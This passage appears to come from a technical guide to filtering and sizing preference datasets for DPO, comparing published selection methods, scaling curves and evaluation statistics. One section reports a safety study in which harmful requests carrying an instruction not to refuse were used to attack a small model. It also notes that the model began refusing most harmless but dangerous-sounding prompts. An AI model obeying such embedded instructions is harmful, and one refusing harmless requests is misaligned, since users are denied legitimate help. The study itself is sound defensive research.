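where U is a gap that only a handful of pairs exceed. A gap of −2 or less gives a probability of 0, so one strongly negative gap is normally enough to rule a pair out. Deng and colleagues use two sources because the external and implicit gaps barely correlate.

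They tested BeeS by training Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4. A low gap here means a negative gap, where the scorer gives the rejected response the higher score.

| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest external gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Highest implicit gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
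| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Lowest external gaps | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Lowest implicit gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Selecting pairs with high external gaps worked no better than random selection on helpfulness and harmlessness, and selecting pairs with high implicit gaps worked much worse than random selection on summaries. BeeS was at or near the top on all three datasets.

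On summaries, even 2,000 random pairs beat the full set of about 93,000. A random sample has the same proportion of wrong labels as the full set, so cleaner data can't explain this. Training for longer on the full set probably made the model worse. A filtered subset can therefore beat the full set just because training is shorter, so a random subset of the same size is a fairer baseline than the full set.

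In a larger test, BeeS picked 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data, for two versions of Llama 3 8B and two versions of UltraFeedback. Training on these pairs gave length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 4.9 to 10.1 points higher than training on random pairs, and 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on all the pairs. The lead over the full set was 6.5 points with Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.2 with Qwen2.5 14B. Deng and colleagues didn't repeat any of these runs.

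They argue on theoretical grounds that random labelling errors make a model underestimate how strongly people prefer one response, while selecting pairs with wide gaps makes it overestimate this. These biases don't necessarily cancel.

### Dropping pairs that are too hard

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) also drop pairs with low implicit gaps. They argue that many of these pairs have correct labels but are beyond the model's capacity.

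To find them, they split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three different splits and average the three losses for each pair.

This validation loss is the standard DPO loss, so it falls as the implicit gap rises, and the easiest pairs have the highest gaps. Difficulty measured this way is fairly stable. Models learned pairs in roughly the same order even when the training data and random seeds differed, and validation loss correlated at about 0.93 with how late a pair was learned.

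Gao and colleagues then train on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of a smaller, cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs. Across four models, adding the harder half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points, with the reward model ArmoRM as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B scored 27.1 with the easiest half and 15.1 with ordinary DPO, while Llama 3 8B scored 24.9 and 18.2. The ordinary DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain.

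Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on the smaller dataset, from the easiest pair to the hardest. The win rate peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. This fits their capacity argument, but each size of model also had its own ranking of the pairs. If larger models place wrongly labelled pairs later in the ranking, more of the pairs before them will be worth using.

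Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset, to test whether they were simply mislabelled, didn't help. But reversing a whole group can only help if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 15% of all labels are wrong and they all fall in the hardest 40%, reversing that group raises its share of wrong labels from 38% to 62%.

Some of the hardest pairs are clearly mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text, and offers three possible answers. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing paragraph about passports. In a better test, reversing only the labels that ArmoRM disputed raised the two models' scores by 0.3 and 0.9 points. Filtering raised them far more, so wrong labels are probably not the whole problem.

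This filter doesn't save compute, because training six models on half the data each takes as much as three runs on the full dataset. Ranking the pairs with a 3B model for use with a 7B one takes less compute, but it worked slightly less well.

### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also rank pairs by implicit reward gap, but they keep the opposite end of the ranking, the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. Negative gaps rank below zero. They compute the gaps with a Llama 3 8B model that has already had preference training, then train a different model on the selected pairs. If the scoring model gives the rejected response a higher implicit reward in at least a tenth of all pairs, it does so in every pair they keep.

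They argue that DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller gaps. This is a good reason to choose small positive gaps, but DPO gives negative gaps even more weight, whether or not the label is right. The weight also depends on the gap under the policy being trained, not the scorer's gap.

The results still favour the method slightly. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu 3 8B, which scored 2.6 before DPO. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three datasets have machine labels.

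| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest implicit gaps, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The lead over random pairs is 0.9 to 1.3 points, about the standard error of a single win rate, though it appears on all four datasets. Random pairs alone provided most of the improvement over the starting model.

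Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on their selected pairs. These models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on random pairs, but for three of the four datasets, models trained on the full set scored higher still.

Filtering Skywork and training on the subset took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full dataset. Training on a tenth of the data should take about 13 minutes, so scoring must have taken most of the 83. A team that trains several policies on the same subset only has to score the data once.

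### Adding the quality of the responses

The gap between two responses' scores doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, also use the average score. GPT-4o writes a reference answer to each prompt, and each response is scored on its similarity to that answer. They drop the third of prompts whose scores vary most, rank the rest by average score, and keep the upper half, which is a third of the original data. With two responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so the first step drops the pairs with the widest gaps, whichever response scores higher.

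This filter doesn't use labels, so a team can also apply it before paying for any. Lee and colleagues estimate that scoring costs half a cent per sample, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback three times with each set of pairs. The selected third averaged 16.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.2 for a random third and 18.0 for all the pairs. On the other two benchmarks, it did about as well as random pairs. (The paper describes these as SimPO runs, but the numbers match its DPO results.)

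With SimPO, the model trained on the selected third scored 25.2, compared with 17.5 for all the pairs and 4.9 for a random third. The model scored 4.0 before training, so training on random pairs had barely changed it. The selected pairs' only advantage may be that they take effect in fewer training steps.

The improvement came from the quality step. With DPO, low-variance pairs selected without a quality check scored 13.7, almost the same as the 13.5 for random pairs in that experiment. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

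Lee and colleagues also use the scores to find suspicious labels. They flag prompts where the cosine similarity between the dataset's ratings and their own scores is low. One flagged prompt asks for only the name of the singer of "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in a film. In UltraFeedback, the correct answer, "LaVern Baker", has a rating of 2.75, while an answer naming Cher has 3.25. The flag is correct in this case, but swapping the two ratings would raise the cosine similarity only from 0.67 to 0.73. Cosine similarity depends heavily on how uneven the scores are, so a rank correlation would be a better test of their order.

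### Filtering for quality without losing topics

Djuhera and colleagues filtered their five datasets into one, called UltraMix. A language model rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and identified its topic, and a reward model scored both responses. The first version kept a pair only if:

- the prompt was good or excellent, and not very easy;
- the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one;
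- the chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for a dataset that contained only code.

Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs. The best of the original datasets, TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), has about 271,000. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 on fourteen benchmarks with the filtered pairs and 54.0 with TuluDPO, but it did worse on instruction-following and code with the filtered pairs.

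Djuhera and colleagues found that the filter had removed too many requests for information and too many reasoning problems. They added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with average prompts but high-scoring responses. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and raised Llama's average to 56.0. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. UltraMix draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO, so some of the gain may come from the mix of sources.

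### Six pairs under five filters

The filters can select very different pairs from the same data. Suppose a team has six labelled pairs and U is 8 for both gaps, so a gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.5.

| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | External gap | Implicit gap | BeeS result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear answer over a rambling one | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.90 |
| B: detailed answer over a decent short one | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.63 |
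| C: excellent answer over a very good one | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| D: right answer over a wrong one to a hard maths problem | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.10 |
| E: poor answer over a good one (wrong label) | 1 | 5 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| F: poor answer over a worse one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |

With so few pairs, we set BeeS and the lowest-gap rule to keep two pairs each. The Alignment Data Map uses the external scores, and all the prompts pass UltraMix's quality checks.

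| Filter | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| BeeS | A, B |
| Lowest validation loss, 50% | A, B, F |
| Lowest implicit gaps | D, E |
| Alignment Data Map | B, C |
| UltraMix | A, B, C, D |

Pairs D and E both have negative implicit gaps, but the label is right in D and wrong in E, so the implicit gap alone doesn't show whether the label or the scorer is at fault. The external score supports the label in D and contradicts it in E. A team could also pay a person 60 cents to check both, which is usually better than discarding a correct label on a hard problem.

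### Clear pairs or hard ones

On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that the pairs with the lowest implicit gaps were far worse than random ones, while Qi and colleagues found them slightly better. The table compares the gains in AlpacaEval points after DPO for the four methods that select from a single dataset. All the scores are length-adjusted except Lee and colleagues'.

| Study | Pairs kept | Scorer | Share kept | Gain over random | Gain over all pairs |
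|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Highest combined gaps | Reward model, plus a model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | 10% | 4.9 to 10.1 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Highest implicit gaps | Models trained on the other half of the dataset | 50% | – | 6.7 to 12.0 |
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest implicit gaps | Model with earlier preference training | 10% | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
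| Lee and colleagues | Low variance, high average | Similarity to a GPT-4o answer | 33% | 3.6 | −1.3 |

Label noise affects how much a team should drop. If 20% of labels are wrong and the scorer is right 90% of the time, 69% of the labels it disputes are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong and the scorer is right 65% of the time, only 9% of the disputed labels are wrong, so dropping them mostly removes correctly labelled pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) found that strict filtering works better when many annotators are careless, and light filtering works better when most are attentive. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of wide-gap pairs during training, and found that this weight needed to be reduced less when the close pairs were unreliable.

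But neither noise nor the type of task can explain the conflict over UltraFeedback, because both studies used the same labels and tested general chat.

The share of pairs kept explains some of the difference. Deng and colleagues' 2,000 lowest-gap pairs were the bottom 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues used the bottom 10%. On SHP, Qi and colleagues' reward model scored 70.6 on RewardBench when trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps, but only 62.8 when trained on the lowest 5%. That 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the lower score. The pairs with the very lowest gaps probably include many bad ones, which make up a smaller share of the wider selection.

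At the other end of the scale, the share seems to matter much less. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum gap in rubric scores until only 1,815 of 148,764 pairs were left, and the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

The evidence is strongest for the choice of scorer. In Deng and colleagues' test on helpfulness and harmlessness, changing only the scorer moved the result for the lowest-gap pairs from 32.0 to 69.8. Their implicit scorer and Gao and colleagues' models were trained on the dataset itself, so a low gap marks a pair that contradicts the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues' scorer was trained on other data, so a low gap may only mark a preference it hasn't learned. Training on these low-gap UltraFeedback pairs improved their policy from 2.6 to 18.4, which is hard to explain if most of the labels were wrong.

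None of these studies swaps the scorers while keeping the policy and training settings fixed, which would settle the question. Qi and colleagues report beating Gao and colleagues' method by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but they used that method to keep only 10% of the pairs, and their description of its rule differs from the published one.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives evidence both for and against dropping difficult pairs. Its models learned more slowly and ended up worse when trained on 5,000 difficult pairs than on 5,000 easy ones, but it also cites earlier work in which dropping difficult pairs hurt performance on truthfulness tasks.

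A team with a small dataset should cut less aggressively than most of these studies did. Cutting 60,000 pairs to 6,000 still leaves plenty to train on, but the same cut would reduce 3,000 pairs to 300. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, started with 5,733 pairs. It ranked them by how much more likely the starting model was to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, and kept the middle 95%. A small team could remove duplicates and the pairs that both an external and an implicit scorer reject, and have people recheck those on which the scorers disagree.

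### Signs that a filter has done harm

Filters can remove whole skills from a dataset. Gao and colleagues found that the harder pairs often involved calculations or languages other than English. After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B scored 14.5 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 30.4 after ordinary DPO. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6.

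Before training, a team should count the pairs in each topic with and without the filter, and set a minimum for each topic it cares about. It should also compare the filtered subset with a random one of the same size, because a model can lose skills just from training on less data. Qi and colleagues' reward model scored 83.5 on reasoning when trained on all the Skywork data and 61.4 when trained on a filtered tenth, but it scored only 63.4 when trained on a random tenth.

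Longer responses are another warning sign. In the Skywork data, the chosen responses that Qi and colleagues kept averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full set. Keeping only the longest tenth of pairs achieved 28% of their method's gain over random pairs on RewardBench. Gao and colleagues' filter raised Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 16.4 points, but by only 12.0 after adjusting for length.

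A low training loss does not mean the model will perform well. Deng and colleagues' models learned the lowest-gap pairs as quickly as the highest-gap ones, but performed far worse after training on them. Wide-gap pairs can make training unstable if β is too low. With β at 0.01 and 6,000 wide-gap pairs, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented this.

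Filtering can also make a dataset reflect the scorer's biases more strongly. A scorer that favours longer responses might agree with 85% of correct labels when the longer response is better, but with only 35% when the shorter one is. If the team keeps only the pairs on which the scorer agrees with the label, the share won by the longer response could rise from 62% to 80%. The team can detect this by comparing how often the longer response wins before and after filtering. Rechecking the labels won't reveal it, because every remaining label is still correct.

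## How many pairs are enough

Filtering can't recover money already spent on labels, so a team has to decide when to stop while it is still buying them. Published results don't agree on a number. In some experiments performance levels off after a few hundred pairs, and in others it is still rising at 100,000. The experiments cover different skills and differ in what the researchers kept constant as the dataset grew.

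### Where the curves level off

Ettinger and colleagues trained the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning on different numbers of preference pairs whose labels were based on model size. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, were still rising when the other two began to drop.

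The pairs came from the same source at every size. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the decline to too much training rather than bad data. They therefore try several dataset sizes with several learning rates and keep the combination that scores best on their development tests. A team using a different learning rate could find its peak well away from 100,000 pairs.

In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. Their model reads long documents as images of text, which takes fewer tokens but makes its answers worse. In each pair, the chosen response is the model's answer when given the document as ordinary text, and the rejected one is its answer when given the image, so the pairs need no human labeling. The model started at 35.1 on a test of reading from images. DPO raised this to 43.3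 with 10,000 pairs, 50.3 with 30,000 and 53.8 with 100,000, with β at 0.1 and the whole model trained each time.

Each doubling added about 4.4 points between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs, but only 2.0 after that. There was also little left to gain, since the same model scored 55.6 on ordinary text. The policy was learning a new way to read, which probably takes more pairs than a change of tone or format. At a much smaller scale, *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) found that, with all other settings unchanged, an image generator improved when its curated dataset grew from 256 to 512 examples, with diminishing returns beyond that.

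### Clean pairs and ordinary ones

The quality of the pairs can matter more than their number. The best rules in ActiveUltraFeedback worked with only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs for DPO, and UltraMix beat a dataset almost 50% larger. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, using an early collection of 16 million pairs. They trained a series of reward models, each on all the pairs gathered so far. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve on the starting model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score, with the largest gains in the later stage, which added the most data. The score rose further when they also added the pairs that curation had rejected, with their labels reversed.

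They also report that an 8B model needed only 1.8% of the 16 million pairs, about 290,000, to beat the best earlier open reward model, a 70B model. This score comes from an early checkpoint in a single long run, not from a model trained to the end on a small selected dataset, so it doesn't show how good a reward model 290,000 pairs could produce.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, ran a similar comparison for DPO, at sizes that a small team could afford. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, then attacked it with harmful requests that included an instruction not to refuse. The ordinary pairs come from the whole dataset, and the clear pairs come from a filtered subset in which one response is safe and the other unsafe. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after training, compared with 34.9% before.

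| Pairs | Ordinary pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 clear pairs) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

With 1,000 clear pairs, the policy did about as well as with 5,000 ordinary ones. The two results, 24.0% and 25.0%, differ by only about three test prompts, and each comes from one run, so this is a tie. The advantage of clear pairs grew with the size of the dataset. Matching 2,000 clear pairs took 40,000 ordinary ones, and no number of ordinary pairs came close to the result for 5,406 clear ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time after training on all the ordinary pairs and never after training on the clear ones.

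Some of the small model's improvement came from refusing more prompts of every kind. After training on the 5,406 clear pairs, it refused 69% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 48%. The Llama model didn't become more cautious in this way.

The filter kept about one pair in twelve. To benefit from the steeper curve without paying for all 63,094 labels, a team has to produce clear pairs from the start, for example by generating responses until it has one that is safe and one that isn't.

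### Datasets too small to help

Guan and colleagues' policies hardly changed with 100 or 200 pairs, and other experiments of this size also found little or no benefit. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using Shakespeare's own lines as the chosen responses and the model's as the rejected ones. DPO raised the continuations' similarity to the original by 0.28 points out of 100 with 65 pairs and by 0.19 with 97. The score varied by about 0.28 points when they resampled from the same model, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

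Feng and Yang then made 325 pairs by giving each of 65 sonnets five rejected continuations, but this produced no gain. They blame the repeated prompts. But with the same batch size, 325 pairs also mean five times as many updates per pass as 65. The loss they describe also leaves out the frozen copy of the starting model, so it does nothing to keep the policy close to that model.

Training on a few hundred pairs can slightly reduce performance. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a system for detecting polarising text scored 0.810 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on 170 to 260 pairs lowered the score to between 0.799 and 0.802. The team's best DPO system, which used pairs that a language model had checked, reached 0.816.

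A team with only a few dozen pairs may do better not to train on them. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the pairs and writes a specification of what people prefer, which then guides responses without training. Across seven datasets, a judge model preferred these responses to a DPO-trained model's in 58% to 65% of comparisons on average. Using 50 pairs instead of 10 made no consistent difference. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method lost to DPO at five of the six sizes tested. The same family of models wrote the specifications and judged the results, which may have favoured the method.

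### Why extra pairs add less and less

Each new pair helps less than the one before, even when it is just as good. The random error in an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent pairs, so each doubling removes about 29% of the remaining error. If this error lowers a policy's score by 10 points at 500 pairs, successive doublings to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs recover 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 points.

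Pairs that resemble one another add even less. If each prompt has k pairs, and ρ is the correlation between what two pairs from the same prompt teach, then n pairs are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, Feng and Yang's 325 pairs would be worth 108. That is only 1.7 times as many as their 65 single pairs. When people do the labelling, a pair on a new prompt is therefore usually a better purchase than another pair on an old one.

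Rare topics need more pairs than the average score suggests. If 1% of prompts concern tax, a random set of 500 pairs includes about five on tax, and a set of 4,000 includes about 40. The policy may still be improving on tax long after its overall score has levelled off, because a 20-point improvement on 1% of the test moves the average by 0.2 points. Labelling 50 pairs selected for tax costs $15 at AlpacaFarm's 30 cents a label, whereas getting 50 by random sampling takes about 5,000 pairs and $1,500.

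The new pairs still need a useful contrast between their responses. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of programming prompts in their data, scores on programming tests fell. They concluded that a prompt's topic doesn't determine what the policy learns from the difference between the two responses.

Extra pairs bring diminishing returns, and drift can make them harmful. DPO's loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards widens, so training on a pair has no natural stopping point. With β at 0.1, widening the gap to 3 means changing the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The same updates change how the policy answers prompts outside the dataset. Adding pairs increases these changes unless the team lowers the learning rate, raises β or stops earlier.

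### Extra data or extra training

Most size curves mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, every policy made two passes over its data in batches of 256 pairs, so a policy trained on 1,000 pairs took about 8 updates and one trained on all 63,094 took nearly 500. They point out that their curves describe a fixed training recipe, not the effect of data alone. Comparing the two columns of their table is fairer because policies in the same row took about the same number of updates, so longer training doesn't explain the advantage of clear pairs.

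An experiment by Feng and Yang separates the effect of more data from the effect of more training updates, although it uses supervised training instead of DPO. They trained GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing, once with two passes over 283,000 examples and once with twenty passes over 28,300. Both runs processed 566,000 examples, counting repeats, and so took the same number of updates. The larger dataset gave an F1 score of 86.2 and the smaller one about 82.9, so fresh examples added just over three points. If the number of passes had been fixed instead, the larger dataset would also have had more updates, and the comparison would have mixed the two effects.

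Training settings can matter more than dataset size or quality. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3 with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4B model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 85% of comparisons, and the worst left the policy below its starting point. The best settings also changed with the data. For the 8B and 14B models, the combination that worked best on Olmo 3's preference pairs was the worst of nine on UltraFeedback. They ran each combination only once and varied the source of the data, not its size. Still, settings that work well at 500 pairs may not suit 4,000.

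### What a reward model needs

ActiveUltraFeedback's reward models needed several times as many selected pairs as DPO. One reason may be that DPO only has to shift one policy in the right direction, while a reward model has to score whatever a policy writes, and picking the highest-scoring responses tends to pick out the model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one response in a thousand. If it is used to pick the best of 8 responses, the pool will include such a response less than 1% of the time, but a pool of 8,192, the largest in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), will almost always include at least one.

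The number of prompts matters too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trains reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. If pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, each prompt's 300 comparisons provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The 300,000 comparisons in this design are therefore not comparable with 300,000 pairs on different prompts.

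*HelpSteer2*, which Nvidia released in 2024, is the best-known case for a small dataset. Nvidia used its roughly 10,000 human-rated pairs to train a 70B reward model that was among the best of its time. On RewardBench, the standard test in 2024, 10,000 careful pairs were nearly enough. The Nvidia model scored 93.9, and the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, later scored 96.4. Liu and colleagues found a much wider gap across seven tests, most of them newer, where the Nvidia model averaged 71.6 and the 8B Skywork model 85.8. Even the 1.7B Skywork model averaged 75.2. Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 human-labelled pairs.

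The benefit of adding data also depends on the type of preference. Liu and colleagues cite work from the same period which found that, with more data, reward models kept improving on objective questions, such as whether an answer is correct, but not on subjective ones.

### A stopping rule

With so much depending on the task, the pairs and the settings, a team has to measure its own curve. It can do this while it collects labels:

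1. Set aside test prompts, put the rest in random order and label them in that order. The first 500 pairs are the smallest set. The first 1,000 include those 500, and so on up to 2,000 and 4,000.
2. When a set is complete, train five policies on it with different random seeds. Choose the learning rate and the number of updates separately for each size.
3. Subtract the average score at the previous size from the new average.
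4. Stop when this gain is smaller than the noise.

If runs vary as much as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, five runs at each size give the gain from a doubling a standard error of 1.7 points, so anything under about 3.4 could easily be chance. Suppose a team gets these win rates against its starting model, at 30 cents a label:

| Pairs | Average win rate | Gain | Cost of the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
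| 500 | 55.0% | 5.0 | $150 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 5.0 | $150 |
| 2,000 | 63.9% | 3.9 | $300 |
| 4,000 | 65.4% | 1.5 | $600 |

The team would stop at 4,000 pairs under the rule, but the true gain from the last doubling could plausibly be anything from −1.9 to 4.9 points, so more labels might still help. A noisy test can make a team stop too early. Before it starts, the team should decide what gain would justify buying more labels and plan enough runs to detect a gain of that size. Detecting a two-point gain takes about 15 runs at each dataset size.

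The team can get a better estimate from the same runs by averaging the gain over two doublings. The win rate rose by 5.4 points between 1,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 2.7 per doubling, and averaging halves the standard error to 0.85. If the square-root rule holds, each doubling adds 71% as much as the one before, so the next would add about 1.6 points and cost $1,200.

As in the pilot for active selection, the spread between runs on the same pairs doesn't show how much the results depend on which pairs were chosen. Once the team has 4,000 pairs, it can measure that effect by training on several separate sets of 500. It should also look at the results for each topic it cares about.

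The training runs cost much less than the labels. At the speed reported in *Less is More*, training an 8B model on 8,000 pairs takes about 2.4 GPU-hours. Twenty such runs would take 47 GPU-hours and cost around $140, excluding tuning and evaluation.

### How a fixed number of passes misleads the rule

This test is simplest to run with two passes over every set, but the rule can then be wrong in either direction. Suppose the same team uses batches of 64 pairs. The last column repeats the win rates from the previous table, for which the team tuned the training at each size.

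| Pairs | Updates in two passes | Win rate after two passes | Win rate with tuned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 51.5% | 60.0% |
| 2,000 | 63 | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| 4,000 | 125 | 64.5% | 65.4% |

With two passes, the first doubling adds only one point, so a team following the rule would stop at 1,000 pairs with a policy that has hardly changed. If the team continues anyway, the next two doublings add 5.5 and 7.5 points. Most of that rise comes from extra updates, and tuned training gets almost the same win rate from 2,000 pairs. But because the curve seems to be getting steeper, the team may think another 4,000 labels are well worth buying.

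Guan and colleagues' results show how a team could stop adding pairs too early. Doubling from 100 to 200 pairs barely changed the attack's success rate, which went from 34.6% to 34.7% with ordinary pairs and from 33.9% to 33.5% with clear ones. Both sizes fit in a single batch, so two passes gave each policy only about two updates. A team that stopped at 200 pairs would have missed the later fall to 0.3%.

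Large sets can lead to overtraining. If a policy gets worse after the team doubles the dataset, the new pairs may be fine and the extra updates may have caused the decline. The team can check by testing checkpoints saved during the longer run. If an earlier checkpoint scores higher than the final one, the team should shorten the training or lower the learning rate before concluding that the data is at fault. Many recipes gradually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle usually scores a little lower than a run planned to finish there.

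To compare sizes fairly, the team can train on each set for longer than it expects to need, save checkpoints and use the best one. It should choose that checkpoint on one group of prompts and report the score on another, or checkpoints that did well by chance will inflate the results. The team doesn't need a full search over learning rates. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so short runs can rule out the worst settings.

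The score should come from the policy's responses rather than the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest held-out loss were, on average, no better than halfway between the best and worst settings.

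## Testing the model the data produces

A policy trained on 750 carefully selected pairs may beat its starting model by ten points, but 750 random pairs might have produced the same gain. To find out whether the selection helped, a team has to train a policy on each set and compare the two with a test precise enough to tell them apart.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a team has $900, enough for 3,000 comparisons at AlpacaFarm's rate. It generates four responses to each prompt and pays annotators to find the best and the worst. That takes four comparisons per prompt, so the team ends up with 750 pairs. It can compare the policy trained on them with three others:

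| Other policy | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Whether training helped at all |
| Trained on 750 random pairs | Whether the selected pairs are better than ordinary ones |
| Trained on 3,000 random pairs | Whether selection was worth its cost |

A team that filters a dataset it has already labelled also needs to compare the model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the full dataset, because the team paid for all the labels either way.

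Everything else should stay the same, including the prompts, the models that write the responses and the starting model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), for example, tests pairs made by just two models, starting from a dataset whose responses came from many. To make the comparison direct, the researchers regenerated all the responses. They trained for 1,000 steps in batches of 128, tried several learning rates and values of β, and chose the settings on a separate set of benchmarks.

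As in the pilot for active selection, the team should draw several random subsets and use several training seeds. It also needs separate sets of prompts for tuning and for the final test, both kept out of the training data.

### How much of a difference is noise

A win rate depends partly on which prompts are in the test. Its standard error is √(p × (1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n the number of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way.

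Comparing two policies takes more prompts, because both win rates are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a test. For two independent win rates, it comes to

prompts per policy = 7.85 × (variance of A + variance of B) / difference²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A single verdict has a variance of 0.25 when wins and losses are equally likely, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9,800 prompts for each policy. With 805 prompts for each, the difference has to be about 7 points to be detected as reliably.

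*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several variants of DPO on only 224 prompts. One variant had a win rate of 52.2% against ordinary DPO, five more wins than an even split, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 59%. Another variant's win rate of 64.7% is too high to be explained by the choice of prompts. But every policy used the same training seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would change with a different one.

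More prompts do nothing about luck in training, so the team still needs repeated runs, as it does for the stopping rule.

### Using the same prompts for both policies

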